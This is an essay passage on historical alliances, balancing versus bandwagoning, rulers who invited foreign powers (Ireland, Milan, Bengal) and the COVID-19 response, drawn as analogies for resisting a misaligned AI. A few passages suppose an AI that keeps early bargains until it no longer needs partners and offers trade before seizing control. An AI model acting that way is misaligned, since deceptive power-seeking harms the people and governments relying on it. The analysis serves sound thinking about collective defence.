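Russia fought on until Napoleon defeated its army at Friedland in June 1807. When they met at Tilsit, Napoleon offered Tsar Alexander I Finland and control of the European part of the Ottoman Empire, according to *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994). In return, Alexander had to join a trade blockade of Britain and press Denmark and Sweden to do the same. The French army stood on his border and Britain had sent little help, so he could hardly have hoped for better. Prussia got no such offer and lost nearly half its subjects. Its foreign minister, Karl von Hardenberg, had advised Alexander to propose an alliance of Russia, Prussia and France against Britain, so even Prussia, the main victim of Tilsit, would have changed sides if Napoleon had let it.

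Alexander took Finland from Sweden, but the blockade damaged Russian trade. In 1809 Russia, by then France's ally, did almost nothing while Napoleon defeated Austria again. Three years later Napoleon invaded Russia with an army that included about 30,000 Austrians and 20,000 Prussians.

Each of these deals was defensible for a government that could not change what the others were doing, but it also weakened someone whose help that government later needed. The same thing happened in the earlier example, where a state took $35 to stand aside.

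### What had changed by 1813

By 1813 every large power on the continent had accepted French terms at least once and had later lost land or suffered an invasion. Spain had been France's ally since 1796, but in 1808 Napoleon deposed its royal family and put his own brother on the throne. Governments now had plenty of evidence that his offers did not last.

But distrust alone brought nobody into the war. Austria and Prussia knew all this about Napoleon when they signed new alliances with him in early 1812. They turned on him only after he had taken more than half a million men into Russia and lost most of them. Prussia declared war in March 1813. Austria first tried to mediate, on terms that would have left France with far more territory than it had held in 1792. It joined the coalition in August, after Napoleon refused those terms. His losses had improved the coalition's odds of winning, and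 his refusal showed that he would not accept even a generous settlement.

British money made free-riding less of a problem, because the states best placed to fight were short of cash. In June 1813 Britain agreed to pay Prussia £666,666 to keep 80,000 men in the field, though Prussia had wanted funding for 100,000. Britain made a similar agreement with Russia. It had paid earlier allies too, but Prussia's conduct in 1794 and 1795 shows that subsidies alone could not hold a coalition together.

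The allies still came close to settling with Napoleon. In November 1813 they offered to let France keep frontiers on the Rhine and the Alps, but he delayed until they withdrew the offer. When he won several battles in February 1814, the Austrian commander sought an armistice. In March, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia signed the Treaty of Chaumont. Each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field, to make no separate peace, and to defend the eventual settlement against France for twenty years. Britain also promised £5 million a year for the other three to share.

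Prussia had broken a similar promise at Basel, so the ban on a separate peace cannot by itself explain why this alliance held. The allied armies were already deep inside France, and any member that left would have given up its say in a victory that was probably close. The allies entered Paris on 31 March.

The following winter the victors quarrelled over Poland and Saxony. In January 1815 Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty against Russia and Prussia with France, which had a king again. Napoleon escaped from exile a few weeks later. The four powers renewed their alliance on 25 March, less than three weeks after the news reached Vienna. Napoleon sent Alexander a copy of the secret treaty, which the king's government had left behind in Paris, but the tsar stayed in the alliance. The four powers could act this quickly because their ministers were already meeting in Vienna, their armies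 were still large, and they all already saw Napoleon as a threat.

### Balancing and joining the winner

Scholars of international relations disagree about whether states normally balance against a strong power or bandwagon with it. Stephen Walt is the best-known defender of the view that they usually balance. Walt (1985) argued in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* that joining the dominant power "means placing one's trust in its continued benevolence", and that it is safer to join states that cannot easily dominate their allies. He thinks governments respond to threats rather than to power alone, and judge a threat by a state's overall strength, nearness, capacity to attack and apparent intentions. In his surveys of alliances in the Middle East and Southwest Asia since the Second World War, he found far more balancing than bandwagoning.

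Walt expects exceptions when a state is weak, when it has no credible allies, or when the war is nearly decided. At least one of these conditions applied in most of the deals described above. Austria in 1801 had no strong ally left on the continent, and Prussia after Austerlitz and Russia after Friedland had good reason to think their side had lost. Basel fits less well, since Prussia in 1795 still had allies and an army, and it left the coalition partly because it wanted land in Poland.

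Schweller thinks Walt overlooks this sort of greed. Walt studied only states that faced a serious threat, and he defined bandwagoning as giving in to whoever posed it. His definition therefore excludes an unthreatened state that joins an aggressor for a share of the gains. Schweller finds many such states. In a treaty signed in 1805, Bavaria promised Napoleon 20,000 soldiers, and he pledged to take every opportunity to increase its ruling family's power. Bavaria, Baden and other middle-sized German states then grew by absorbing smaller neighbours. Before attacking the Dutch in 1672, Louis XIV had similarly bought the support or neutrality of nearly every power that had previously opposed him, including England, whose king received £225,000 a year.

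Schweller goes further and argues that the coalition of 1813 would never have formed if Napoleon had not attacked his own allies and neutral states. This is hard to prove, but the alliances of 1812 support it. Austria and Prussia were still willing to work with Napoleon then, and Russia had kept most of its bargain with him for several years.

Some states joined the final coalition against Napoleon because it looked likely to win. Bavaria deserted him on 8 October 1813, eight days before the battle of Leipzig began, once Austria had guaranteed its independence and promised compensation for any land it gave up. A defence against a misaligned AI might gain members in the same way, and it could lose them just as fast after an early defeat.

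### How typical the outcome was

Scholars built balance-of-power theory largely on modern European history, so Napoleon's defeat cannot serve as an independent test of it. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, looked for evidence elsewhere. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, collected the project's eight case studies:

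- Assyria and its neighbours, 900–600 BCE
- the Greek city-states and Persia in the fifth century BCE
- the Greek states and the rise of Rome around 200 BCE
- India, about 600–232 BCE
- the rival states of ancient China
- the expansion of the Roman Republic
- the Americas, 1400–1800
- East Asia, 1300–1900

The researchers examined how each system turned out and what its members did. If the theory is right, power should normally remain divided between two or more leading states. They classed a system as hierarchic if one state dominated most of it politically and militarily. They counted an action as balancing only if its aim was to stop a state that might come to dominate the whole system. States could balance by forming alliances, building up their own strength or copying the strongest state's methods. A state that sided with the rising power against a local rival was bandwagoning, even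 if it felt safer as a result.

Kaufman and colleagues report that the outcome in these cases "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". Eight chosen cases, two of them about Rome, are not enough to estimate how often balancing has failed across all of history. Balancing also sometimes succeeded, as when the Greeks kept Persia out, with some help from the sea between them. But the cases do refute the idea that a bid for domination reliably produces a coalition able to stop it. Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, similarly concluded that four books on the subject gave strong grounds for doubting that balance is the normal condition of international politics.

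Kaufman and colleagues explain why balancing often falls short. States leave resistance to those nearest the danger, and a would-be conqueror can reward some of them for staying out. Powerful people inside a state can oppose reforms that would strengthen it. It may also be unclear which of several strong states is the real danger. Qi Haixia's *Balancing in Ancient China* describes how the other states checked first Wei and then Qi, but not Qin. Qin belonged to the coalition that broke the state of Qi in 284 BCE, and by 221 BCE it had conquered all the other states.

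Kaufman and colleagues, following the historian Ludwig Dehio, attribute the repeated restoration of Europe's balance to powers on its edges, above all Russia, that entered its wars. Humanity has no such outside powers to help it, so this advantage may not carry over to AI. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, studied five centuries of alliances and found frequent balancing against the strongest land power in Europe but much less against the leading sea power. As power at sea became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller, and states allied with it more often than against it. Levy and Thompson's explanation is that sea powers were more interested in markets than in other great powers' territory. An AI that offered trade and valuable services and asked for no land might provoke as little resistance, even if it would later be able to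 take whatever it wanted.

### The value of a second try

The sixth coalition won 22 years after the wars began. Its members could lose repeatedly and fight again because Napoleon usually left a defeated great power with its government, much of its territory and some soldiers. For example, he limited the Prussian army to 42,000 men in 1808, but Prussia could still expand it quickly in 1813. Britain was safe behind its navy and could keep financing allies, while Russia had room to retreat.

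Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt to form a winning coalition has a 25 per cent chance of success. A group that gets six attempts then has about an 82 per cent chance (1 − 0.75^6) of succeeding at least once. This assumes that nobody learns from the failures. European governments did learn, but slowly, and it took Napoleon's disaster in Russia to make them act on what they had learned.

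Against an AI of roughly human-level power, people might get several attempts too. If it broke a promise to one government while others could still contain it or shut it down, they would have a warning like the one Prussia received over Hanover. A much stronger system might not break a promise until resistance was already hopeless, as happened to some rulers who called in a foreign conqueror. An AI planning ahead would also have reason to keep its early bargains, at least until it no longer needed its partners. Governments that had seen it do so for years would find it harder to unite against it than Napoleon's enemies did.

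## Rulers who invited a stronger outsider in Ireland, Milan and Bengal

Most governments that made separate deals with Napoleon did so after he had beaten them or their allies. Other rulers have sought a powerful foreigner's help, usually against an enemy nearer home. Diarmait Mac Murchada did this in Ireland in 1166, Ludovico Sforza in Milan in 1494 and Mir Jafar in Bengal in 1757. Each got the help, and within ten years foreigners controlled his country.

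### Ireland, 1166 to 1175

In the 1160s Ireland had several kings, the strongest of whom claimed to be high king over the rest. Diarmait, king of Leinster in the south-east, relied on the high king, Muirchertach Mac Lochlainn, for protection. In 1166 Mac Lochlainn blinded the foster-son of one of his main allies, and the ally changed sides and helped to kill Mac Lochlainn, as History Today's *The Other Invasion* recounts. Ruaidrí Ua Conchobair of Connacht then became high king. One of Ruaidrí's supporters, Tigernán Ua Ruairc, had a grudge against Diarmait for carrying off his wife in 1152. Ua Ruairc attacked Leinster, Diarmait's own nobles rebelled, and Diarmait fled overseas.

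The main source for what followed is Gerald of Wales's *The Norman Conquest of Ireland*. Gerald's brother and two of his uncles fought in the invasion, so he tends to flatter the invaders. He says Diarmait found Henry II, who ruled England and much of France, in Aquitaine and swore allegiance to him. Henry was busy and gave Diarmait only a letter allowing Henry's subjects to help him. *The Song of Dermot and the Earl* (CELT's online edition), a French poem that draws on the account of Diarmait's interpreter, likewise says that Henry gave him only a promise.

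In Bristol, Diarmait had the letter read aloud several times and offered pay and land, at first without success. He then met Richard de Clare, known as Strongbow. Strongbow had good reason to seek his fortune elsewhere, because Henry had refused to recognise his title as earl of Pembroke, according to Beresford (2019), in *DIB entry of the day*, a short biography from the Dictionary of Irish Biography. Diarmait offered Strongbow marriage to his daughter Aífe and the succession to Leinster. Flanagan (2019), in *DIB entry of the day*, cautions that no independent evidence confirms the promise of the succession, though Strongbow did gain Leinster. Diarmait also promised the town of Wexford to two half-brothers from Wales, Robert fitz Stephen and Maurice FitzGerald.

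Diarmait went home in 1167 with a few men, and Ruaidrí let him keep part of Leinster in return for hostages. Fitz Stephen followed in 1169 with about 400 soldiers, and together they took Wexford. Ruaidrí then marched into Leinster. *The Conquest of Ireland* (Giraldus Cambrensis, 2001), the fuller text of Gerald's chronicle, describes the negotiations. Ruaidrí tried to buy off fitz Stephen. When that failed, he offered Diarmait all of Leinster and a close alliance if he would help drive the foreigners out. Diarmait refused, but the two kings made peace. Diarmait kept Leinster, accepted Ruaidrí as high king and handed over a son as hostage. He also secretly promised to bring in no more foreigners and to send those already there home once Leinster was quiet.

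Instead, Diarmait wrote to Strongbow that he had regained Leinster and that the rest of Ireland would easily follow. Strongbow landed in August 1170 with about 200 knights and 1,000 other troops, captured Waterford and married Aífe. While Diarmait was negotiating the surrender of Dublin, two Anglo-Norman captains stormed the city. The invaders then gave it to Strongbow rather than to Diarmait, which Beresford takes as a sign that they were loyal to Strongbow. Diarmait was still king, but he no longer controlled the army that kept him in power. When he attacked lands outside Leinster, Ruaidrí executed the hostages, including Diarmait's son and grandson.

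Diarmait died in May 1171 and Strongbow took over Leinster. Henry, worried that one of his own barons was becoming too powerful, arrived with an army that October. Strongbow gave up Dublin, Wexford and Waterford and held the rest of Leinster as Henry's tenant.

In 1175 Ruaidrí made his own bargain with Henry, the Treaty of Windsor. He accepted English control of Leinster and Meath and agreed to pay tribute, and Henry recognised him as high king over the rest of Ireland and promised to restrain the settlers. Mac Shamhráin (2019), in *DIB entry of the day*, observes that the treaty had no satisfactory means of enforcement. Settlers kept taking land, Ruaidrí could not control his own vassals, and by 1177 Henry was granting away Irish kingdoms that his men had not yet conquered.

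### Milan, 1494 to 1500

Ludovico Sforza governed Milan as regent for his nephew, Duke Gian Galeazzo, although the duke was old enough to rule. The duke's wife wanted her husband to have real power, and in January 1494 her father became king of Naples. Ludovico feared that the new king would attack. Charles VIII of France had an old family claim to Naples, so Ludovico encouraged him to come and take it. He offered the French money, free passage through his territory and the use of the port of Genoa, which Milan controlled.

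Charles entered Italy in September 1494 with about 25,000 men. Gian Galeazzo died in October and Ludovico became duke. Charles took Naples in February 1495, with so little resistance that the other Italian states were alarmed. In March Ludovico joined Venice, the pope, Spain and the German emperor in a league against Charles, whom he had invited. Charles had to fight his way home. His cousin Louis of Orléans, who claimed Milan through his grandmother, seized the Milanese town of Novara, but Ludovico got it back by treaty that autumn.

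For three years Ludovico seemed to have used the French and got rid of them. Then in April 1498 Charles died after hitting his head on a door frame, and Louis became king. Louis promised Venice part of the duchy in return for help, and in 1499 his army overran the rest within weeks. Ludovico fled to Austria. He returned with Swiss mercenaries in February 1500 and retook the city of Milan, but in April his Swiss troops refused to fight the Swiss in the French army. The French captured him, and he died in a French castle in 1508. Venice had also invited the French in for a share of the gains, but Louis attacked it in 1509 and it temporarily lost most of its mainland territory.

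The invitation is harder to blame in Milan than in Ireland. Charles already wanted Naples, other Italians were urging him to come, and Louis would have claimed Milan whatever Ludovico did. But the campaign of 1494 showed how easily a French army could march the length of Italy.

### Bengal, 1756 to 1765

Bengal was nominally a province of the Mughal empire, but its governor, the nawab, was independent in practice. Siraj ud-Daulah became nawab in 1756 and soon made enemies. He demoted Mir Jafar, one of his senior generals, and alienated the Jagat Seths, the bankers who handled much of the state's money. He also quarrelled with the British East India Company over its fortifications and seized its settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive recaptured the town for the Company, which made peace with the nawab in February 1757.

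Within weeks, Company officials were plotting with the bankers and Mir Jafar to replace the nawab. In a secret treaty, Mir Jafar promised the Company 10 million rupees and land near Calcutta. He also promised another 7.7 million in compensation to the town's inhabitants and large gifts to Clive and other officers. He agreed to pay for the Company's troops whenever he asked for them.

At Plassey, in June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against the nawab's roughly 50,000. Much of the nawab's army never fought, because Mir Jafar and other conspirators held their troops back. Siraj fled, Mir Jafar's son had him killed, and Mir Jafar became nawab.

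Mir Jafar began his reign deep in debt to the Company because the treasury held less than the conspirators had supposed, and he needed the Company's soldiers whenever another enemy appeared. He approached the Dutch as a possible counterweight, but the British defeated them in 1759. The following year the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who gave it the revenue of three districts in return.

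Mir Qasim moved his capital further from Calcutta and trained a new army. When the Company's merchants refused to pay the duties that Indian merchants paid, he abolished them for everybody. War followed in 1763, and the Company put Mir Jafar back on the throne. In 1764 it defeated the combined forces of Mir Qasim, the Mughal emperor and the ruler of neighbouring Awadh at Buxar. Mir Jafar was still nawab when he died in February 1765. That August, eight years after the Company had been a trading company asking for compensation, the emperor granted it the right to collect the revenue of Bengal in return for 2.6 million rupees a year.

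### What the inviters knew

Little suggests that any of these men failed to see the danger. Norman lords had conquered England and much of south Wales in the previous century, and Diarmait attracted their descendants by offering them land, so he can hardly have expected them all to go home. Gerald gives Ruaidrí a speech before the peace of 1169 about rulers who had called in foreigners to settle domestic quarrels. Gerald probably composed the speech, and several of its examples are legends, but the danger was evidently familiar to an educated man of the time.

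Ludovico knew that France was far stronger than Milan and that Louis of Orléans claimed his duchy, but nobody in 1494 could have known that Charles would die at 27 and leave Louis the throne. Mir Jafar had watched the Company make peace with Siraj in February and begin plotting against him by the spring. He and his fellow conspirators still underestimated how far the Company would go, perhaps because its army was small and it seemed to want only money and trade.

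Desperation explains Diarmait's first decision better than ignorance does. In 1166 he had lost everything, and even a risky ally improved his prospects. Desperation cannot explain his letter to Strongbow, which he wrote because he wanted to be high king. By then he had Leinster back, and Ruaidrí had offered to help him expel a few hundred foreigners, who would never again be so easy to remove. Mir Jafar's situation was between Diarmait's in 1166 and Diarmait's when he wrote to Strongbow, since he had kept his life and his fortune but could not count on keeping either under Siraj.

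Diarmait and Mir Jafar may also have thought little about what would happen after their deaths. Diarmait was about 60 when Strongbow landed, and Mir Jafar was in his sixties at Plassey. Both died on the thrones they had wanted. If they only wanted to rule for the rest of their lives, their invitations more or less worked, although Diarmait lost a son and a grandson and Mir Jafar spent nearly three years out of power. Other people suffered most of the harm. Diarmait's surviving sons lost Leinster. In Bengal, the Company went on collecting most of its revenue through the famine of 1769–70, which may have killed millions of people.

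Diarmait may even have meant to deceive Strongbow. Irish custom did not let a daughter pass on a kingship, and Diarmait had sons. History Today suggests that he may have intended the marriage only to cement the alliance. If so, he promised Strongbow a kingship he had no right to give, even though Strongbow had enough soldiers to take it.

Fear that somebody else would make the deal first also played a part. An officer named Yar Lutf Khan had offered to become nawab with the Company's support shortly before Mir Jafar did. If Mir Jafar had refused, the Company would probably have tried to install Yar Lutf Khan instead, and Mir Jafar would have had to serve under him. Ludovico had similar worries, because exiles from Naples and a leading cardinal were pressing Charles to invade, and a French army that came without Milan's help might have come as Milan's enemy. In Ireland, Ruaidrí's attempt to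 buy off fitz Stephen shows that Diarmait's rivals could bid for the same soldiers.

### Why the bargains did not hold

An invented example shows how much these motives matter. Suppose a kingdom is worth 100 and an exiled king has a 10 per cent chance of regaining it alone, so his prospects are worth 10. A foreign ally would raise the chance to 90 per cent and asks for 30 of the 100 in return. If the ally keeps its word, inviting it is worth 0.9 × 70, or 63, to the king.

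After the victory, however, the ally has an army in the capital. Suppose it would have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war against the king, and that fighting would leave each of them 10 worse off. The ally can expect 70 from a war and the king only 10, so the ally will not settle for less than 70 and the king will keep between 10 and 30. Allowing for the chance that the campaign fails, the invitation is worth between 9 and 27 to him.

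An exile who foresees this may still send the invitation, since he has only 10 to lose. A ruler with a secure 60 should not, because he would gain 3 if the ally kept its word and lose at least 33 if it didn't. But if a rival is about to invite the same ally and would leave him with 5, the ruler also does better to invite it first, even though he expects it to betray him. The rival can reason the same way, and both then invite the ally.

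This is the commitment problem that Fearon described, except that the inviter causes the shift in power himself, because the help he asks for eventually makes the promise unenforceable. Diarmait could have threatened to join Ruaidrí against fitz Stephen's 400 men, but the same threat would have meant much less to Strongbow after the fall of Dublin. Mir Jafar could have refused to pay the Company if he had not needed its troops to stay in power. Ludovico did better for a while because he still had his own state and could find allies against the French, but in 1499 Venice, the nearest of those allies, sided with the French.

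A promise also did not bind everyone who could take advantage of the new situation. Louis XII had promised Ludovico nothing. Henry Vansittart, the governor who deposed Mir Jafar, arrived after Clive had left for England. In Ireland, Strongbow kept his agreement with Diarmait, but his king, Henry II, took the ports.

### Invited powers that kept to their terms

France helped the American colonists against Britain and then left. In the treaty of alliance of February 1778, it renounced Bermuda and any claim to the parts of the North American mainland that had been British. About 5,500 French soldiers landed in 1780 under the comte de Rochambeau, who served under George Washington's command. They and a French fleet made possible the decisive victory at Yorktown in 1781. The main French force sailed away in December 1782. The Americans, rather than France, arguably strained the bargain. They had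 promised not to make peace without France, but secretly agreed preliminary terms with Britain.

The French government was no more generous than Henry II. It wanted to weaken Britain, and American independence did that without any French conquest. Conquest would also have been very hard, because the Americans had their own army and governments, and France would have had to supply a garrison across an ocean while still facing the British navy. If the ally in the example above had only a 30 per cent chance of winning a war against its host, and would lose 25 by fighting one, it could expect only 5 from breaking its word, much less than the 30 it had been promised.

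The United States became far more powerful in Western Europe after 1945 than France had ever been in America. Lundestad (1986), in *Empire by Invitation*, argued that American influence expanded even more strikingly than Soviet influence in the first years after the war, and that West European governments had largely asked for it. Britain's foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, for example, pressed for the alliance that became NATO in 1949. The Americans stayed, and they did not always respect their hosts' independence. They secretly funded parties in the Italian election of 1948, and West Germany, which was under occupation, had little choice about the troops on its soil. Yet when President de Gaulle told allied forces to leave France in 1966, they were gone within about a year, whereas Mir Jafar could not have ordered the Company out of Bengal.

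So the outcome depends on more than the outsider's strength. The United States could have defeated France far more easily than the Company could have defeated all of Bengal in 1757. But it wanted willing allies against the Soviet Union, and its voters would hardly have supported a war to keep bases in a friendly democracy. The French government also did not depend on American soldiers to stay in office, whereas Diarmait and Mir Jafar both needed the foreigners to hold power at home. That dependence may have mattered more than the size of the foreign army.

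### The invitations that left no conquest

People remember the invitations that ended in conquest, so a list drawn from famous histories will exaggerate the danger. Diarmait's invitation was fairly ordinary, though it had an unusual result. History Today notes that Irish kings had hired foreign mercenaries before, and that exiles had long taken refuge on both sides of the Irish Sea. Thompson (2024), in *A High-King for the Opposition*, says that later generations made Diarmait a scapegoat for the wider conquest.

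Thompson's thesis is about Diarmait's great-grandfather, Diarmait mac Maíl na mBó, who was also king of Leinster. In 1051 he sheltered Harold Godwinson, a nobleman whom the king of England had driven out. Harold sailed back the next year with nine ships, and his family recovered its power. The Irish did not take over England, and few people now remember their involvement.

This selection bias can make takeovers look much more common than they were. Suppose rulers made 200 such invitations and 20 of them, or 10 per cent, ended with the outsider in control. If historians recorded 18 of those 20 but only 9 of the other 180, a reader would find 27 cases and conclude that two invitations in three end in a takeover. Kokotajlo's three conquests and the three cases in this section come from the same sort of selection.

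But counting every hired band would bias the estimate the other way. Leinster was far too weak to conquer England, so Harold's safe return is weak evidence of how a stronger helper would have behaved. Strongbow's 1,200 men were dangerous partly because the ruler of England could follow them. A fair estimate would need a list of invitations to outsiders who were able to take over, chosen without regard to outcome. It would also have to include cases that look like successes only because the account ends too early, as Ludovico's would if it ended in 1497.

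## The international response to COVID-19

The virus that causes COVID-19 could not bargain with governments the way Napoleon did when he offered Hanover to Prussia, or the East India Company did when it made Mir Jafar nawab. It could not pay a state to stand aside or promise to attack a rival first, so states only had to agree on the danger and share the work of fighting it. They shared scientific knowledge quickly and on a large scale, but when masks, medicines and vaccines ran short, most of them looked after their own people first.

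### How the warnings spread

In December 2019 doctors in the Chinese city of Wuhan noticed several cases of an unusual pneumonia, and on 30 December the city's health commission sent its hospitals two urgent notices. The fullest account of what followed is *COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, set up the panel at its member states' request, under former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia. The WHO heard of the outbreak on 31 December in three ways. Taiwan's disease control agency emailed to ask about news reports, a monitoring website carried a translation of one of them, and the WHO's office in China found a public bulletin from Wuhan. None of these was a formal notification from the Chinese government. The WHO alerted all governments on 5 January.

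The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the whole genome of the virus by 2 January, but no sequence was public until 11 January, when Zhang Yongzhen, who led a team in Shanghai, released one through an Australian colleague. Officials had told laboratories not to publish without permission, and they closed Zhang's laboratory the day after the release. One of the most useful acts of cooperation in the pandemic therefore came from scientists acting without their government's permission.

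Chinese experts confirmed on 20 January 2020 that the virus was spreading between people, and Wuhan locked down three days later. On 30 January the WHO declared an international emergency, its highest level of alert at the time, when it knew of only 98 cases outside China, in 18 countries. Most governments still did little until March, and the Panel calls February "a lost month".

It gives two reasons. Most governments did not grasp how serious the threat was or know how to respond, and while they were unsure, waiting seemed less harmful than drastic action against a disease that might prove minor. But delay is dangerous when an infection grows exponentially. If cases double every four days, a government that waits 28 days faces 128 times as many.

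Neither reason involves rivalry, and a single world government might have made the same mistake. The International Health Regulations, a binding treaty, also contributed to it. They required the WHO to verify reports step by step, and in the Panel's view they emphasised what states should not do more than what they should do. The WHO could have told countries in early January to assume that the virus was spreading between people, but it kept to the evidence it had.

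Governments also had years of warning. After the influenza pandemic of 2009, at least 11 commissions wrote 16 reports on preparing for the next pandemic, but governments never carried out most of the recommendations. One commission proposed spending an extra $4.5 billion a year to reduce pandemic losses that could exceed $6 trillion over the century.

Countries with recent experience of a dangerous outbreak tended to react faster. SARS, a related virus, killed only 774 people in 2003, but governments in East and South-East Asia reorganised their health agencies because of it, and several of them later contained COVID-19 well. Governments elsewhere had access to the same information about SARS. The United States scored highest in one well-known preparedness index, but the index's scores did not predict which countries would cope.

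### Closed borders and export bans

In January, the WHO's emergency committee recommended no travel restrictions. The United States nevertheless barred most foreigners who had recently been in China from 2 February, and in March it extended the ban to travellers from most of Europe without consulting European governments. By late April, according to the UN's tourism agency, every destination in the world had some travel restriction.

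Closing a border could be compatible with international cooperation. New Zealand closed its border early, combined this with testing and quarantine, and kept deaths very low until most of its people had been vaccinated. But travel bans also punish countries for reporting outbreaks. Scientists in southern Africa promptly told the world about a new variant, Omicron, in November 2021. Within days Britain, the EU and the United States restricted travel from the region, although the variant was already spreading elsewhere. Under the International Health Regulations, states promise to report outbreaks and not to interfere unnecessarily with travel and trade. A government has less reason to report an outbreak if it expects other states to respond with unnecessary restrictions.

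Export bans harmed other countries more directly. By March 2020 the world could make only about 60 per cent of the protective equipment it needed. A World Trade Organization note, *Export Prohibitions and Restrictions* (2020), counted 80 countries and customs territories that had restricted exports by 23 April, mostly of medical goods such as masks and ventilators. (The Panel puts the number at 75 countries.) Trade rules allow temporary bans to relieve critical shortages, but WTO members are supposed to report them. With the EU counted as one member, 46 members had imposed restrictions and only 13 had reported any.

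Export bans create something close to a prisoner's dilemma. A country that bans exports keeps more masks at home whatever the others do, but if every country does it, those with no factories go without. Countries with factories may also be unable to get materials and parts. The WTO also warned of a domino effect, because a state that can no longer rely on imports has a reason to close its own market and make everything at home, at a much higher cost.

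Even close allies withheld supplies from each other. In early March 2020, Germany and France stopped masks from leaving the country while Italy was asking its EU partners for help. Within about two weeks, the EU had replaced most of these national bans with controls on exports from the bloc as a whole. It later bought vaccines jointly and offered them to its 27 members in proportion to population, so Bulgaria had the same right to early doses as Germany. EU members had a common market, a court and decades of practice in bargaining with each other, all of which the world as a whole lacks. They still put their own supply ahead of that of countries outside the EU. In March 2021 Italy, with the European Commission's approval, blocked a shipment of 250,000 vaccine doses to Australia.

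### Vaccines within a year

Researchers cooperated far better than governments did. Once they had the virus's genome, they could design tests and vaccines without waiting for a sample. By 20 January, when there were fewer than 600 known cases, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund, was sponsoring work at the American company Moderna and at Oxford University. Pfizer, another American company, developed its vaccine with BioNTech of Germany. The WHO's Solidarity trial tested possible treatments on more than 11,000 patients in 30 countries. By June, a large British trial had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives.

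In April 2020 experts considered 12 to 18 months an optimistic timeline for a vaccine. Britain gave the first dose outside a trial on 8 December, less than eleven months after Zhang released the genome. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths over the following year in 185 countries and territories, excluding China. The estimate assumes that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines, so it is probably too high. But even a much lower number would make the vaccine campaign one of the most successful joint efforts in the history of medicine.

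Companies and governments were less willing to share knowledge that could be sold. In May 2020 the WHO set up a pool for sharing patents, data and manufacturing know-how. Forty-one countries supported it, but according to the Panel, nobody had contributed anything to it a year later.

### COVAX and the queue for doses

COVAX was the main attempt to share the vaccines themselves. The WHO, UNICEF, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations and Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines for poorer countries, set it up in April 2020. More than 190 countries and territories eventually took part. COVAX planned to buy several vaccines in bulk, so that no country depended on a single one succeeding, and to start by giving every country enough for the most vulnerable 20 per cent of its people. Donors would pay for 92 poorer countries, and the other countries would pay for their own doses.

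Rich countries supported COVAX and bought their own doses at the same time. By spring 2021, several had ordered enough to cover their populations twice. They did this partly as insurance, since nobody knew in 2020 which vaccines would work. But factories could fill only a limited number of orders at once, and COVAX had started without any money, so it ordered months after they did and waited longer for doses.

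In January 2021 COVAX still expected to meet its target of 2 billion doses that year. Devex reported that it later cut its forecast to 1.9 billion and then to 1.425 billion. It delivered almost 1 billion. An independent evaluation for Gavi attributed the shortfall to early and aggressive buying by rich countries, India's halt to vaccine exports and possibly manufacturers giving COVAX low priority. COVAX had relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and India stopped exporting in spring 2021 because of its own catastrophic wave of infections. Supplies improved late in the year, and UNICEF's *COVAX* (2022) reports that 323 million doses arrived in December alone.

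Medical Xpress (2021) reported that high-income countries had given 149 vaccine doses per 100 people and low-income countries nine. The gap would have been wider without COVAX, which supplied 79 per cent of the doses that low-income countries received in 2021.

Researchers have tried to work out how many people died because of this, but their estimates answer different questions:

| Source | What the model changes | Further deaths averted |
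|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues | Every low-income country vaccinates 20% of its people by the end of 2021 | About 81,000 in those countries |
| Watson and colleagues | Every low-income country vaccinates 40% | About 200,000 in those countries |
| Wells and Galvani | Countries reach the 20% target | 156,900 |
| Wells and Galvani | Countries reach the 40% target | 599,300 |
| Moore and colleagues | Countries share vaccines fully and equally | 1.3 million worldwide |

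Watson and colleagues give their results for low-income countries as percentages, 45 and 111 per cent more than the 180,300 deaths that vaccines prevented there. The other figures come from a later evaluation of COVAX for Gavi. Wells and Galvani were commenting on the Watson study, so their numbers are not independent evidence. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* also modelled 20 poorer countries in the first months of vaccination. It found that they could have avoided more than half their deaths if they had vaccinated as fast as rich countries. Receiving the same number of doses, but earlier, would have prevented between 6 and 50 per cent of deaths, depending on the country.

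All of these models assume that countries could have used the extra doses. 3ie, a research organisation that worked on the first evaluation, found that by December 2021 COVAX had sent low-income countries enough vaccine to give 22 per cent of their people a first dose, but only 9 per cent had received one. Health services were short of staff and equipment, some doses arrived close to their expiry date, and by the time deliveries picked up many people had lost interest in being vaccinated. Late delivery caused some of these problems, so they can't all be blamed on weak health systems.

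The worldwide estimates of about 600,000 to 1.3 million deaths equal 3 to 7 per cent of the 19.8 million deaths that vaccines are thought to have prevented. This suggests that developing vaccines quickly mattered more to the number of lives saved than dividing them fairly, though it does not excuse the hoarding, which did the most harm to people with the least protection. If national competition sped up vaccine development, it may have prevented more deaths than it caused.

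### Did rivalry speed up the vaccines?

A company normally waits for trial results before it builds a production line. In 2020 governments paid companies to build production lines while trials were still running, and accepted that they would lose the money if a vaccine failed. One US agency alone had committed $14 billion to vaccines, treatments and tests by November. In a white paper on the lessons of COVAX, Gavi (2022) says that international bodies cannot easily take risks of this size.

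Governments might pay more for a vaccine if they expect to receive it first, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country with 4 per cent of the world's people can spend $10 billion to get a vaccine early, with only enough early doses for a population the size of its own. If it keeps them all, it gets $25 billion in benefits. If it shares them with the world in proportion to population, it protects only 4 per cent of its own people early and gets $1 billion in benefits, so it won't pay. Twenty-five such countries could split the cost at $400 million each and all gain more than they spent, but each would prefer to let the others pay. Letting the buyer go first avoids this free-riding, and other countries still benefit later from a vaccine that might otherwise have taken longer to arrive.

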